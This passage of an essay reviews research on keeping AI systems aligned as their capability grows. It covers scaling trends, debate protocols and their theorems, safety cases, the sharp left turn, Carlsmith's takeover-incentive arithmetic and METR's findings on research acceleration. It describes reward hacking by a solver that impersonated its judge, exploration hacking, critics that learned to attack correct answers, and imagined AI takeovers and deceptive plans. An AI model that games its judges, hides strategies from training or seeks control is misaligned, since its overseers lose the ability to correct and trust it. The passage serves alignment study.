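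Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second kind was negligible on their tasks, which have clear correct answers. Where the training objective is wrong, they worry that its error would come to dominate, because better models would reduce both the variance and the first kind of bias towards zero. This matters for limit definitions, because a highly capable model trained on a bad reward would then fail consistently rather than erratically. The experiment gives some reason to expect erratic failures from models that are still imperfect at what their training rewards, but hardly any reason to be less careful about the reward.

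### Risky answers across 255 models

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) more directly measured risk-related answers across a range of model sizes. They trained 255 language models from scratch, 85 on each of three text collections, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. They then measured how much probability each model gave to the risky answers in 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour.

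As models grew, they assigned more probability to risky answers about self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence. Answers that expressed scheming or resistance to correction did not show the same increase. For each tenfold increase in computation, the probability of scheming answers changed by between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on the text collection. The probability of answers expressing resistance to correction fell by between 0.03 and 0.39 points.

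This is evidence against the idea that every dangerous tendency grows with scale. The evidence is limited because the models were small and had only been trained to predict text, without the later training that makes a model an assistant or an agent. Giving more probability to an answer in favour of self-replication is also very different from copying oneself to another computer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that gaming increased after reinforcement learning, which shows how much later training can add to these tendencies.

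The trends are also too weak to be very reassuring. If the steepest decline, 0.39 points per tenfold increase in scale, continued through six more tenfold increases, the probability of answers that resist correction would fall by only another 2.3 points. Even a small effect from later training could outweigh that decline.

Held and colleagues fit their trends with a power law. If the error on some kind of test is αF^(−β), where F is the amount of computation, the ratio of the errors on two kinds of test is

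G(F) = γF^(Δβ)

with γ for the gap at the start and Δβ for the difference in how fast the two errors shrink. Two lines with different slopes eventually cross. On one of the text collections, models were at first worse at predicting Singaporean English than Nigerian English, but the order reversed at about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Similarly, the failure that is most common in today's models may not be the most common in larger ones, so a developer who ranks problems by a test at a single size may work on the wrong one.

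### How far a trend can be extended

A trend is most reliable when only one thing changes. Gao and colleagues could predict the result for 60,000 answers because the language model, the reward model and the prompts stayed the same. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data, training methods and the work people give it. The move from chat to tools changed the situations in which Claude had to behave well, and a flawless record in chat would not have revealed the problem.

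Extrapolating a trend along even a single dimension can miss a threshold. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance, but above that number they all improved with more data. Someone who had stopped at 1,500 comparisons might have concluded from the almost flat results that more data made no difference.

Some sudden changes in performance come from how it is measured. Held and colleagues found that the probability a model gives to the right answer often improves smoothly while its accuracy does not, because accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. Dangerous tasks can also be all-or-nothing. Suppose a theft of company secrets takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that manages each step 80 per cent of the time succeeds in about 1 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds in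 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent in 82 per cent. A tester who records only completed thefts would see almost none before a sharp rise, but would get earlier warning by recording success on individual steps.

Tests that rely on reading what a model writes work only if the writing still shows the model's reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A falling rate of detected misbehaviour on such tests could therefore mean that models behave better or that the tests miss more of it.

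Being pleased with current models is therefore consistent with being worried about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about the future. A developer in that position can at least test the trends by writing down what each one predicts for the next model before training it. A wrong prediction would be a reason to stop relying on that trend, even if the new model behaved better than expected.

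## Training methods meant to stay safe at any level of capability

A developer who relies on trends has to check them again with every new model. Some researchers would rather have a training method that stays safe however capable the trained model becomes. This combines the two approaches to defining alignment. The method is a real procedure, so nobody has to work out what a perfect version of some existing agent would want. Its safety also must not depend on a guess about how capable the model will be, and avoiding such guesses was a main reason for considering arbitrarily capable systems.

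### Three kinds of robustness to scale

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant introduced the usual vocabulary in *Robustness to Scale* (2018). He calls a proposal robust to scale if it keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, when an AI's capabilities change.

A system is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on its being weak. If the chess robot's owner locks the sedatives in a cupboard, the robot's best way to win is to play good chess, but only until it learns to open cupboards. Garrabrant suggests looking for such problems by imagining that whatever the AI is optimising for were maximised, which is close to Yudkowsky's omnipotence test.

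Robustness to scaling down means that safety doesn't depend on the system being strong. Garrabrant's example is an AI that takes only actions it predicts people would approve of. This may be fine if the predictions are perfect. But if they are slightly wrong, and the AI layers many of these predictions, the errors can multiply until it is pursuing a goal that looks random.

Robustness to relative scale means that the parts of a system don't need to be equally powerful. Suppose one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the first part improves faster, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses.

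Garrabrant accepted that people may have to build a system that isn't robust to scale and be careful not to push it too far, but he thought they should at least realise they are doing this. He worried a lot about plans that lacked robustness, because he thought AI was early in its growth and that large increases in capability could come quickly.

Christiano replied that he was less interested in scaling down, because developers can measure whether a component is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. He thought there was often good evidence about relative scale too. His own scheme probably needed only the assumption that one more training update doesn't make a model much better. Another commenter answered that this may not be enough if the model plays two roles, since training could improve it faster at one than the other. Shimi also doubted that relative scale was as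 fundamental as the other two kinds, because both parts usually learn by the same method in adversarial training. He suggested reducing the other two to whether a proposal breaks in the limit of optimality and whether it works *only* in that limit.

Measurement addresses worries about scaling down well, because the component already exists. It helps much less with worries about scaling up, which concern a model that nobody has built. A commenter drawing on the study of complex systems was not satisfied even with proposals that look robust, since properties that seem independent of scale mostly hold only over some orders of magnitude. A method that has worked through a thousandfold increase in computing power could still fail during the next thousandfold increase. A proof could cover every scale, but only if its assumptions also hold at every scale.

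### An agent that helps train its successor

Christiano wanted alignment methods to be scalable, meaning that they should go on working as the learning algorithms underneath them improve. In ALBA, one of his proposals, each aligned agent helps to train a slightly more capable one. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post about the proposal, *ALBA*, summarised the steps:

1. A person trains an agent to choose the actions that the person would rate most highly straight away. The agent makes no better decisions than the person, but it makes them faster.
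2. The agent, perhaps with the person, becomes part of a slower process that makes better decisions. For example, one copy of the agent might split a question into parts and hand them to other copies.
3. This process takes the person's place and trains the next agent.

If every handover preserves alignment, a chain of any length does too. But if each handover has an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, a chain of 50 has only about a 60 per cent chance of preserving it throughout.

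Armstrong objects that a chain can fail even if no handover goes wrong. If nobody thinks to test very strange situations, the best anyone can hope for is that the agents' rewards converge on the one in his example, which matches human happiness only in circumstances people have thought about. Eventually one agent becomes powerful enough to take over. It does so with the full agreement of its predecessor, which shares its objective, and pushes the world into circumstances where maximising that reward is disastrous for people. This happens without any agent's goal drifting. When Armstrong asks at what point the agents went out of alignment, he finds several defensible answers, including the human at the start. He concludes that it makes little sense to call an agent "still aligned" at a higher capacity.

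Christiano replied that by "aligned at capacity c" he had meant an agent that tries, with competence c, to do what people want on *every* input, not only everyday ones. If people can see that maximising a certain reward conflicts with their interests, an agent that gives its successor this reward has not done its best for them. An agent might still give its successor such a reward because it doesn't know how to tell the successor to leave people in control, or because its training fails to carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Christiano regarded these as problems to deal with one by one. The commenter who summarised ALBA added that the overseer improves at every step, so it should be able to judge stranger situations than the original person could.

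Christiano's reply answers the example well, since the reward there stays the same only because nobody along the chain notices its limits. A second commenter expected a subtler failure, in which each reward conflicts with human interests in ways that people discover only when they feel the consequences. The reply also relies on what it means to try, and Dai had found it hard to say when a badly mistaken agent still counts as trying. Christiano called his abstractions a likely place for his entire approach to break down.

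### Debate

ALBA works only if the overseer can recognise good decisions. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a judge to supervise systems much stronger than itself. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The AI traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can check without reading the rest of the code.

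The 2018 proposal included a theorem about how much a limited judge can achieve in this way. For example, in a board game that always ends within 100 moves, whether the first player can force a win depends on far too many possible games for anyone to inspect. But if one debater claims that the first player can force a win and the other denies it, they can settle the matter by playing the game, with the debater who made the claim moving first. The judge only has to check who won. If both play perfectly, the debater who moves first wins exactly when the claim is true.

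Many other questions can take the form of such a game. They make up the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. By the theorem, a judge whose time is limited in the same way can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. If the judge can also cross-examine the debaters for consistency, debate covers a larger class called NEXP.

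Optimal play may require unlimited computing power, so this result describes a limit, and real debaters can still fail. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number x is prime, when it is the product of two different primes. Both debaters can quickly check that x isn't prime, but no known fast method on an ordinary computer finds its factors. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which, and it loses if it challenges the wrong one.

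This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues note arose without prompting in earlier experiments. A 2024 protocol avoids it by making debaters write out the complete argument, but this gives up the main advantage of debate, that nobody has to produce or read the whole argument.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In prover–estimator debate, one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one as in earlier forms of debate. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

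In the example, Bob can report that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that he doesn't know which, so each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Suppose for simplicity that a person could check a range directly. If Alice bets that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she can't profit from a flaw that she can't find herself.

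Bob might defeat an honest Alice's sound argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, so the protocol works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears if two of the eight are flawed. If those two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a 1 in 4 chance of being flawed and the conclusion changes every time, so ρ = 4. A 100-step proof is much less stable if any false step ruins it. If one step chosen at random is false, each step has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong and the proof always fails, so ρ = 100.

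For an argument with d levels of subclaims, the main theorem has two parts:

- An honest Alice who knows the answers and has a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Against any Alice, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is how often her answers are correct and η is a small margin.

Alice's payoff can only be about as high as an honest Alice's if nearly all her answers are correct. An unstable argument loses even when it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but doesn't lead people to accept false claims. Developers can also see from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded, so they can avoid relying on her answers if it hasn't.

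The theorem does not refer to Alice's absolute ability, so in that respect it holds at any level of capability. But it does depend on Bob's computing power relative to hers. He may need more than she has, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims she uses at a time. This term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

Under a second theorem, which concerns training, Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε if the debaters come close enough to an equilibrium, where neither can do much better by changing its policy. The theorist chooses the tolerance ε, and the conditions become strict when it is small. For 95 per cent accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3, ε/ρ^(d+1) is 0.01/256, or about 0.00004. The argument must then be stable, and Alice must be able to answer its subclaims, on all but about one question in 25,600. Each debater's payoff must also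 be within 0.00004 of the best available, although the last round alone can be worth up to 1. These conditions are sufficient and may not all be necessary, but it would be hard to show by experiment that a neural network meets them.

The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

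### What a guarantee assumes about training

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) asked what else a developer would have to show. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Theirs relies on an asymptotic guarantee, which they define as an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. This guarantee is about a trained model that comes close to the best play its training can reach, whereas Christiano used "asymptotically aligned" to describe a system with infinite computing power.

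The imagined model does AI research inside a company. It works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. The argument has these main parts:

| Assumption | How to support it | Evidence in the 2025 sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers win when both debaters play well | Mathematics | Prover–estimator debate, given stability |
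| Training gets close to the best play for both debaters | Mathematics and training experiments | Results for much simpler games |
| The debaters don't hold back strategies that would earn more reward | Training experiments and inspection of the network | Ideas, but no reliable method |
| The judge makes few systematic errors | Experiments with people and with models that imitate them | Proposals for trial debates |
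| Errors stay rare after deployment and can't add up to a disaster | Continued training and analysis of the particular use | An argument for one restricted setting |

Only the first row is purely mathematical. Buhl and colleagues didn't think that anyone could make a strong case with existing techniques.

The third row concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Turner's agent that stays away from the blueberry does something similar. A developer could sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate what the debater should have been able to find. Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in this framing because it requires only evidence that the model isn't passing up a lot of reward, not a definition of scheming or of the model's true goals. This avoids much of the difficulty of separating goals from competence,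 but only if the reward is trustworthy.

The judge is a model that simulates human judgement, since people are too slow to judge every debate. Random errors in its judgements should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. A debater might also win by giving a word one meaning in one subclaim and a different meaning elsewhere. A judge that sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice, and prover–estimator debate doesn't prevent this.

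Hard questions have no independent record of the right answers, so the sketch compares the model's answers with those of an imaginary process that would explore every argument and counterargument and have each one judged. Nobody could run this process, so the safety case for a real model still depends partly on an idealisation, and on the claim that the idealised process would reach the truth.

After deployment, the developer keeps training the model through debates about its actual work. This is meant to keep the error rate low as the work changes, but a low error rate is enough only when a few errors can't do much damage. Suppose the model takes 10,000 actions before each reset and, on average, at most 0.1 per cent of them, or 10, are bad. That leaves a comfortable margin if sabotaging a research project takes 100 coordinated bad actions, but the guarantee is useless if one is enough. Although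 the theorem about debate applies at any level of capability, the safety case also assumes that the model isn't *extremely* superhuman, for instance to rule out its manipulating its own training.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. It argues that engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers tend to use them to justify a system after building it. This objection is weaker against a sketch that specifies both the training and the deployment, but a developer who started the case only after training might find it too late to collect evidence about exploration.

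### Does training reach honest play?

The most encouraging test of convergence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and a critic that argued against the solution got the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

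Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained comments impersonating the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. For the safety case, the lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because the model would keep training against the judge for as long as it was in use.

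Kenton and colleagues also made solvers and critics from different stages of training play each other. Neither side seemed to improve much after about 40 per cent of training, and they weren't cycling through the same strategies. This is consistent with training having reached an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. Accuracy levelled off below what the same model could reach with correct answers, and the researchers don't know why.

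The critic did not become honest. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training without such restrictions leads by default to fooling the judge. Even with the limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them. The solver's answers still improved, which may be enough if people only use the answers. But the theorems about debate don't cover this game, because it had only one critique and didn't repeatedly divide claims into subclaims.

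Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models with prover–estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. The models did not learn to play honestly. They exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative patterns. Guan and Hou conclude that training may fail to find an equilibrium even if the rules of the game reward it, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The first conclusion is sound, but the evidence for the second is weak. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and training ran for at most 100 rounds. The theorem also requires that an honest prover be able to answer the subclaims, and models this small may have been unable to answer many of them.

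Evidence on exploration is also mixed. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training restored its accuracy despite the instruction, though they call this a relatively mild test. In 2026 experiments, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed unwanted behaviour more slowly when judges were weaker and debates were longer.

### Can the judge tell who is right?

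*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with assigned sides. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, whereas talking to a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when several people's answers were combined by weighted voting.

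Each question had two possible answers, and people who had read a debate still chose the wrong one 42 per cent of the time. How much this harms training depends on how the errors are spread across questions. If people had a 58 per cent chance of judging each question correctly, averaging many verdicts would favour the truth on every question. But if they reliably got the same 42 per cent of questions wrong, training would reward the false answer on those questions, however many people voted.

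The results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. The inconsistency matters because, under the safety case, a model would do the everyday judging.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. On programming and logic problems, debate helped in three of five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

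A large gap in general ability between debater and judge was not enough for debate to succeed. In one successful pair, the debater could solve 74 per cent of the programming problems by itself and the judge could solve 65 per cent. An unsuccessful pair had a wider gap, with 65 and 52 per cent. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result supports Garrabrant's concern about relative scale more than Shimi's doubts about it. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing before deployment whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. A developer would have to repeat that test for each new pair of models, even if the debate protocol stayed the same.

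## How capable a system an alignment solution has to cover

Repeating a safety test for every new pair of models works only while people can run the test, understand the result and act on it. How long they need to be able to do this depends on how capable a system they must align by themselves. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, in a written conversation moderated by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

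Ngo agreed that it seems very difficult for people to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more optimistic partly because he wasn't sure people would have to, since AIs would eventually be doing most of the alignment work. People might need to align only the first systems that are good at alignment research, which would then help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky objected to several parts of this plan and asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument.

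### Whether AI can help before it is dangerous

In one reply, Yudkowsky said that once somebody can build AI that becomes dangerously superhuman when scaled up, he expected at best three months to two years in which only a few groups have it. He argued that one of them has to use its AI in that time to stop everyone else from scaling up theirs, which he called a pivotal act. He thought this would take a very powerful system, because if people could do it without one, they could do it already. To illustrate how much power is needed, he gave the example of self-replicating molecular machines that melt all the world's graphics processors, though he did not propose building them.

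Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, making progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this was even more dangerous than designing molecular machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He argued that if people could safely use an AI for that, they could use a less dangerous one for some other pivotal act first.

Ngo thought it might help that research means solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output has effects in the world, and that a powerful mind working on certain subjects comes close to strategies that can do great harm. He compared this to a system that drives red cars. Making it very good at driving them also brings it close to driving blue ones, even if it has never driven a blue car.

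The two agreed more about mathematics. Ngo thought an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without goals in the real world. Yudkowsky did not rule this out, and said that if one machine-checkable proof would save the world, he would make it his top priority. But he knew of no pivotal act that needs only proofs. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences.

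Ngo replied that an AI could have a little of this ability without having a lot. For example, an AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days could be very good at those and still lose track of what it was doing over a month. Yudkowsky already considered such limits a sensible precaution, but not a sufficient one. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens that could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold extension. He would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold one, but expected it to happen eventually.

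Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about ability, and the theorem about world models supports it. But the red car example shows only that the ability is readily available. Whether an AI doing research would use it depends on what the AI is trying to do, and Ngo's plan needs only a long enough period in which AIs are very useful and don't try to take over. Yudkowsky mostly expected the period of roughly human-level AI to last less than five years.

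He thought of making such an AI more capable as running the same system with larger search limits and on more processors. The game-playing program MuZero could search more deeply in this way but GPT-3 could not, which was one reason he doubted that dangerous AI would look exactly like GPT-3. Developers have since built language models that can be made more capable in a similar way, by letting them reason for longer before they answer.

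### The case for planning for the limit

In 2022, Soares gave a reason to expect that good behaviour in weaker systems won't last. He predicted that at some point an AI's abilities would generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its alignment would not. He called this the sharp left turn.

Soares's argument relies on a difference between skills and goals. An AI with false beliefs about bridges will design bridges that fall down, so the world corrects errors of fact, and many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason. Nothing corrects an AI in this way if its goals differ from ours, because it can be right about everything and still want something else. His main analogy was human evolution. Selection for genetic fitness produced people who can go to the Moon, a skill nobody was selected for, but who also use contraception.

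If he is right, testing each model before building the next gives much less protection than it seems to. Models would pass the tests until the jump, and then the tests would stop being informative just when a failure could be fatal. An alignment method would therefore have to be robust to scaling up before anyone needed that robustness.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that evolution is a poor guide here. Our ancestors learned a great deal during their lives, but most of it was lost when they died. Once culture let people pass on what they had learned, their abilities grew far faster than natural selection could act on their motives. AI developers already train networks on enormous amounts of accumulated knowledge, so Pope saw no similar untapped source of rapid gains for AI. This is a strong objection to using the human case as a forecast. It is weaker if AI systems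 take over the research on their own successors, because discoveries would then accumulate with less and less human supervision.

The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. They argue that developers train AI systems but do not design what the systems want. Rewarding helpful behaviour produces a tangle of drives that merely went along with helpfulness in training. As an AI gets more options, it finds ways to satisfy those drives that don't involve people. In one of their examples, evolution favoured human ancestors who liked the taste of energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Even if it didn't hate anyone, a superintelligence that pursued such drives would use up the resources people need to live.

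How much a slightly wrong goal leaves for people depends on the form of the goal. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between h for human flourishing and x for something else it likes almost equally:

- If it maximises 0.99h + x, it gives people nothing, because each unit is worth slightly more elsewhere.
- If it maximises 0.99 log h + log x, it gives people about 49.7 units, because each further unit of the same thing is worth less to it.
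- If people do not appear in the goal at all, they get nothing under either formula.

A small error is therefore fatal under the first formula, while under the second people lose about half of everything. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the third case, in which the AI has a drive that went along with helpfulness in training but that it can satisfy better without people once other ways of doing so exist. In that case, "slightly wrong" describes the AI's behavior in training, and its goal may be entirely wrong.

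The book also argues that developers get only one try. They can study and correct an AI while it is too weak to overpower humanity, but their methods have to work once it is strong enough. The two situations necessarily differ, because the AI has the option of overpowering humanity only in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on Earth but can rarely repair after launch. This part of the argument requires a method to work at the first level of capability where failure is irreversible, not at unlimited capability, and nobody knows in advance exactly where that level is.

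### Carlsmith's lower standard

Carlsmith agrees that alignment looks extremely hard if an AI is going to take irrevocable control of the future, improve itself and optimise whole galaxies, because its makers would have to foresee everything they would ever want to correct. He doubts that anybody has to build such an AI. He also doubts that people ever had that much control over the future, or needed it for the future to be good.

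In his notes, he asks only for safe access to the main benefits of superintelligence, including some provided by superintelligent agents. Those agents need not share human values, as long as people can control them and get good work out of them. He also thinks large numbers of fast AIs only somewhat smarter than people might provide many of the same benefits more safely.

His standard makes alignment depend partly on an AI's surroundings. An AI compares an attempt to seize power with its best alternative, such as continuing to do useful work. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and the alternative at 60. It gains from an attempt only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. Better security can keep the chance at 10 per cent, so that the AI behaves well even though it would like to take over. A successor with exactly the same values but a 90 per cent chance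 of success would try. It would therefore be true that the first AI is safe, but this would not imply that its successor is.

Carlsmith wants to avoid situations where AIs could easily take over if they chose. By the time someone builds a superintelligent agent, the world may have defences that can stop any single one from taking over. He finds it harder to see how people could avoid depending on the motives of all such agents together. If only superintelligent agents can keep each other in check, people have to rely on them not to cooperate against humans or crowd humans out while competing with each other.

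In a 2025 reply to the book, Carlsmith argued that where people have to rely on an AI's motives, the AI must reject rogue actions on the inputs it will actually receive, but it doesn't need values that would be good to maximise. The image that gets the highest possible "cat" score from an image classifier may look like coloured noise, but the classifier can still recognise every cat that people photograph. Similarly, an AI's idea of harm may be strange in extreme cases and still be good enough to make it refuse to disable its monitoring.

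He concedes that this is difficult. Nobody can safely test an AI by offering it real catastrophic options, the AI may fake good behaviour because it knows that people are testing it, and people may be unable to judge work that is better than their own. In his notes, he adds that the degree of control developers need over an AI's motives changes as its surroundings change.

The rate of success may also have to be very high. If AIs get 1,000 real opportunities for takeover and reject each with an independent probability of 99.9 per cent, there is only a 37 per cent chance that they reject them all. With a fixed disposition, the rejections would not be independent, which could make the outcome much better or much worse. A capable agent also partly decides which inputs it will receive, for instance by asking for access to another computer, so developers cannot list the inputs that will occur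 before they know how the agent behaves.

In 2023, Soares described a further difficulty, using the example of an AI whose developers have trained it to abandon any deceptive line of thought. As the AI gets better at research, it learns to restate a problem in abstract terms, solve it there, and translate the solution back. No single step looks like deception, but the resulting plan works because it misleads the developers. Misleading them would in fact help, and a better reasoner has more ways to discover this. An AI that also examined its finished plans could still reject this one, but only if it recognised the deception in an unfamiliar form. So its ability to reject deceptive plans has to improve along with its reasoning, and Soares expects that this won't happen in a sharp left turn.

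In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky had also objected to relying on rules. He argued that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal may require complicated behaviour, and achieving the same results through regulations would take a vast number of rules. This objection applies well to an AI that gets things done by following rules, but less well to refusal, because an AI can decline to disable its monitoring without knowing how to achieve anything. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who had read the first conversation, commented that agents that follow rules are easier to trust because they are easier to reason about, and that people willingly accept less competence in return.

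Ngo suggested that training on a lot of data that rewards obedience might make obedience about as strong in an AI as the survival instinct is in people. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximise genetic fitness, which people do not have. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them aim at it. Yudkowsky answered that hard optimisation for one thing still produces attachment to whatever accompanies it during the optimisation. Ngo's reply is stronger for language models, because they learn about obedience from text before anyone starts to reward it. But an attachment to something else, such as the approval of whoever is typing, would also fit most of the training that rewards obedience.

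Yudkowsky thought that people would have to try designing an agent that lets them shut it down, and see each attempt fail, before they understood why it is hard. Readers can't check that argument. Carlsmith's standard is better for judging a particular system, because it requires no more than people need. But Yudkowsky and Soares still have a reason to look ahead, because if laboratories keep building stronger agents, the inputs that will occur soon include some that no present model could have exploited.

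### How quickly the target moves

A developer who expects AI to help with alignment needs time to use that help. The best evidence on how much time there is comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Over about 11 weeks from August to October 2026, a small METR team examined unpublished Anthropic data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the data included the performance of unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing figures and surveys, and that the team interviewed about 15 employees.

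METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

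According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the rest of research. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the team found most informative, because Anthropic removed information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

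A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked this out from METR's public findings. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half a unit of progress a month. If the total has doubled to two units while computing power still contributes half a unit, better methods must contribute one and a half, or three times as much as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple assumption is that

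progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling that progress with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, and then raises her guess to about ten because the easiest discoveries get used up first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. The agreement is striking, but her result is sensitive to her assumptions. If labour counted for twice as much as experiments, with exponents of 2/3 and 1/3, tripling the progress would take only about 5.2 times the labour.

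These findings support part of what Ngo expected in 2021. AI systems are contributing heavily to difficult research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low. But the measured effect is on capabilities. If alignment research does not speed up as much, the period in which AIs are helpful and not yet very dangerous gets shorter. At twice the pace, a developer who thought it had three years to prepare for some level of capability has 18 months, and less if the pace keeps rising. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but that requires the acceleration to keep compounding, which a single year of data can't establish.

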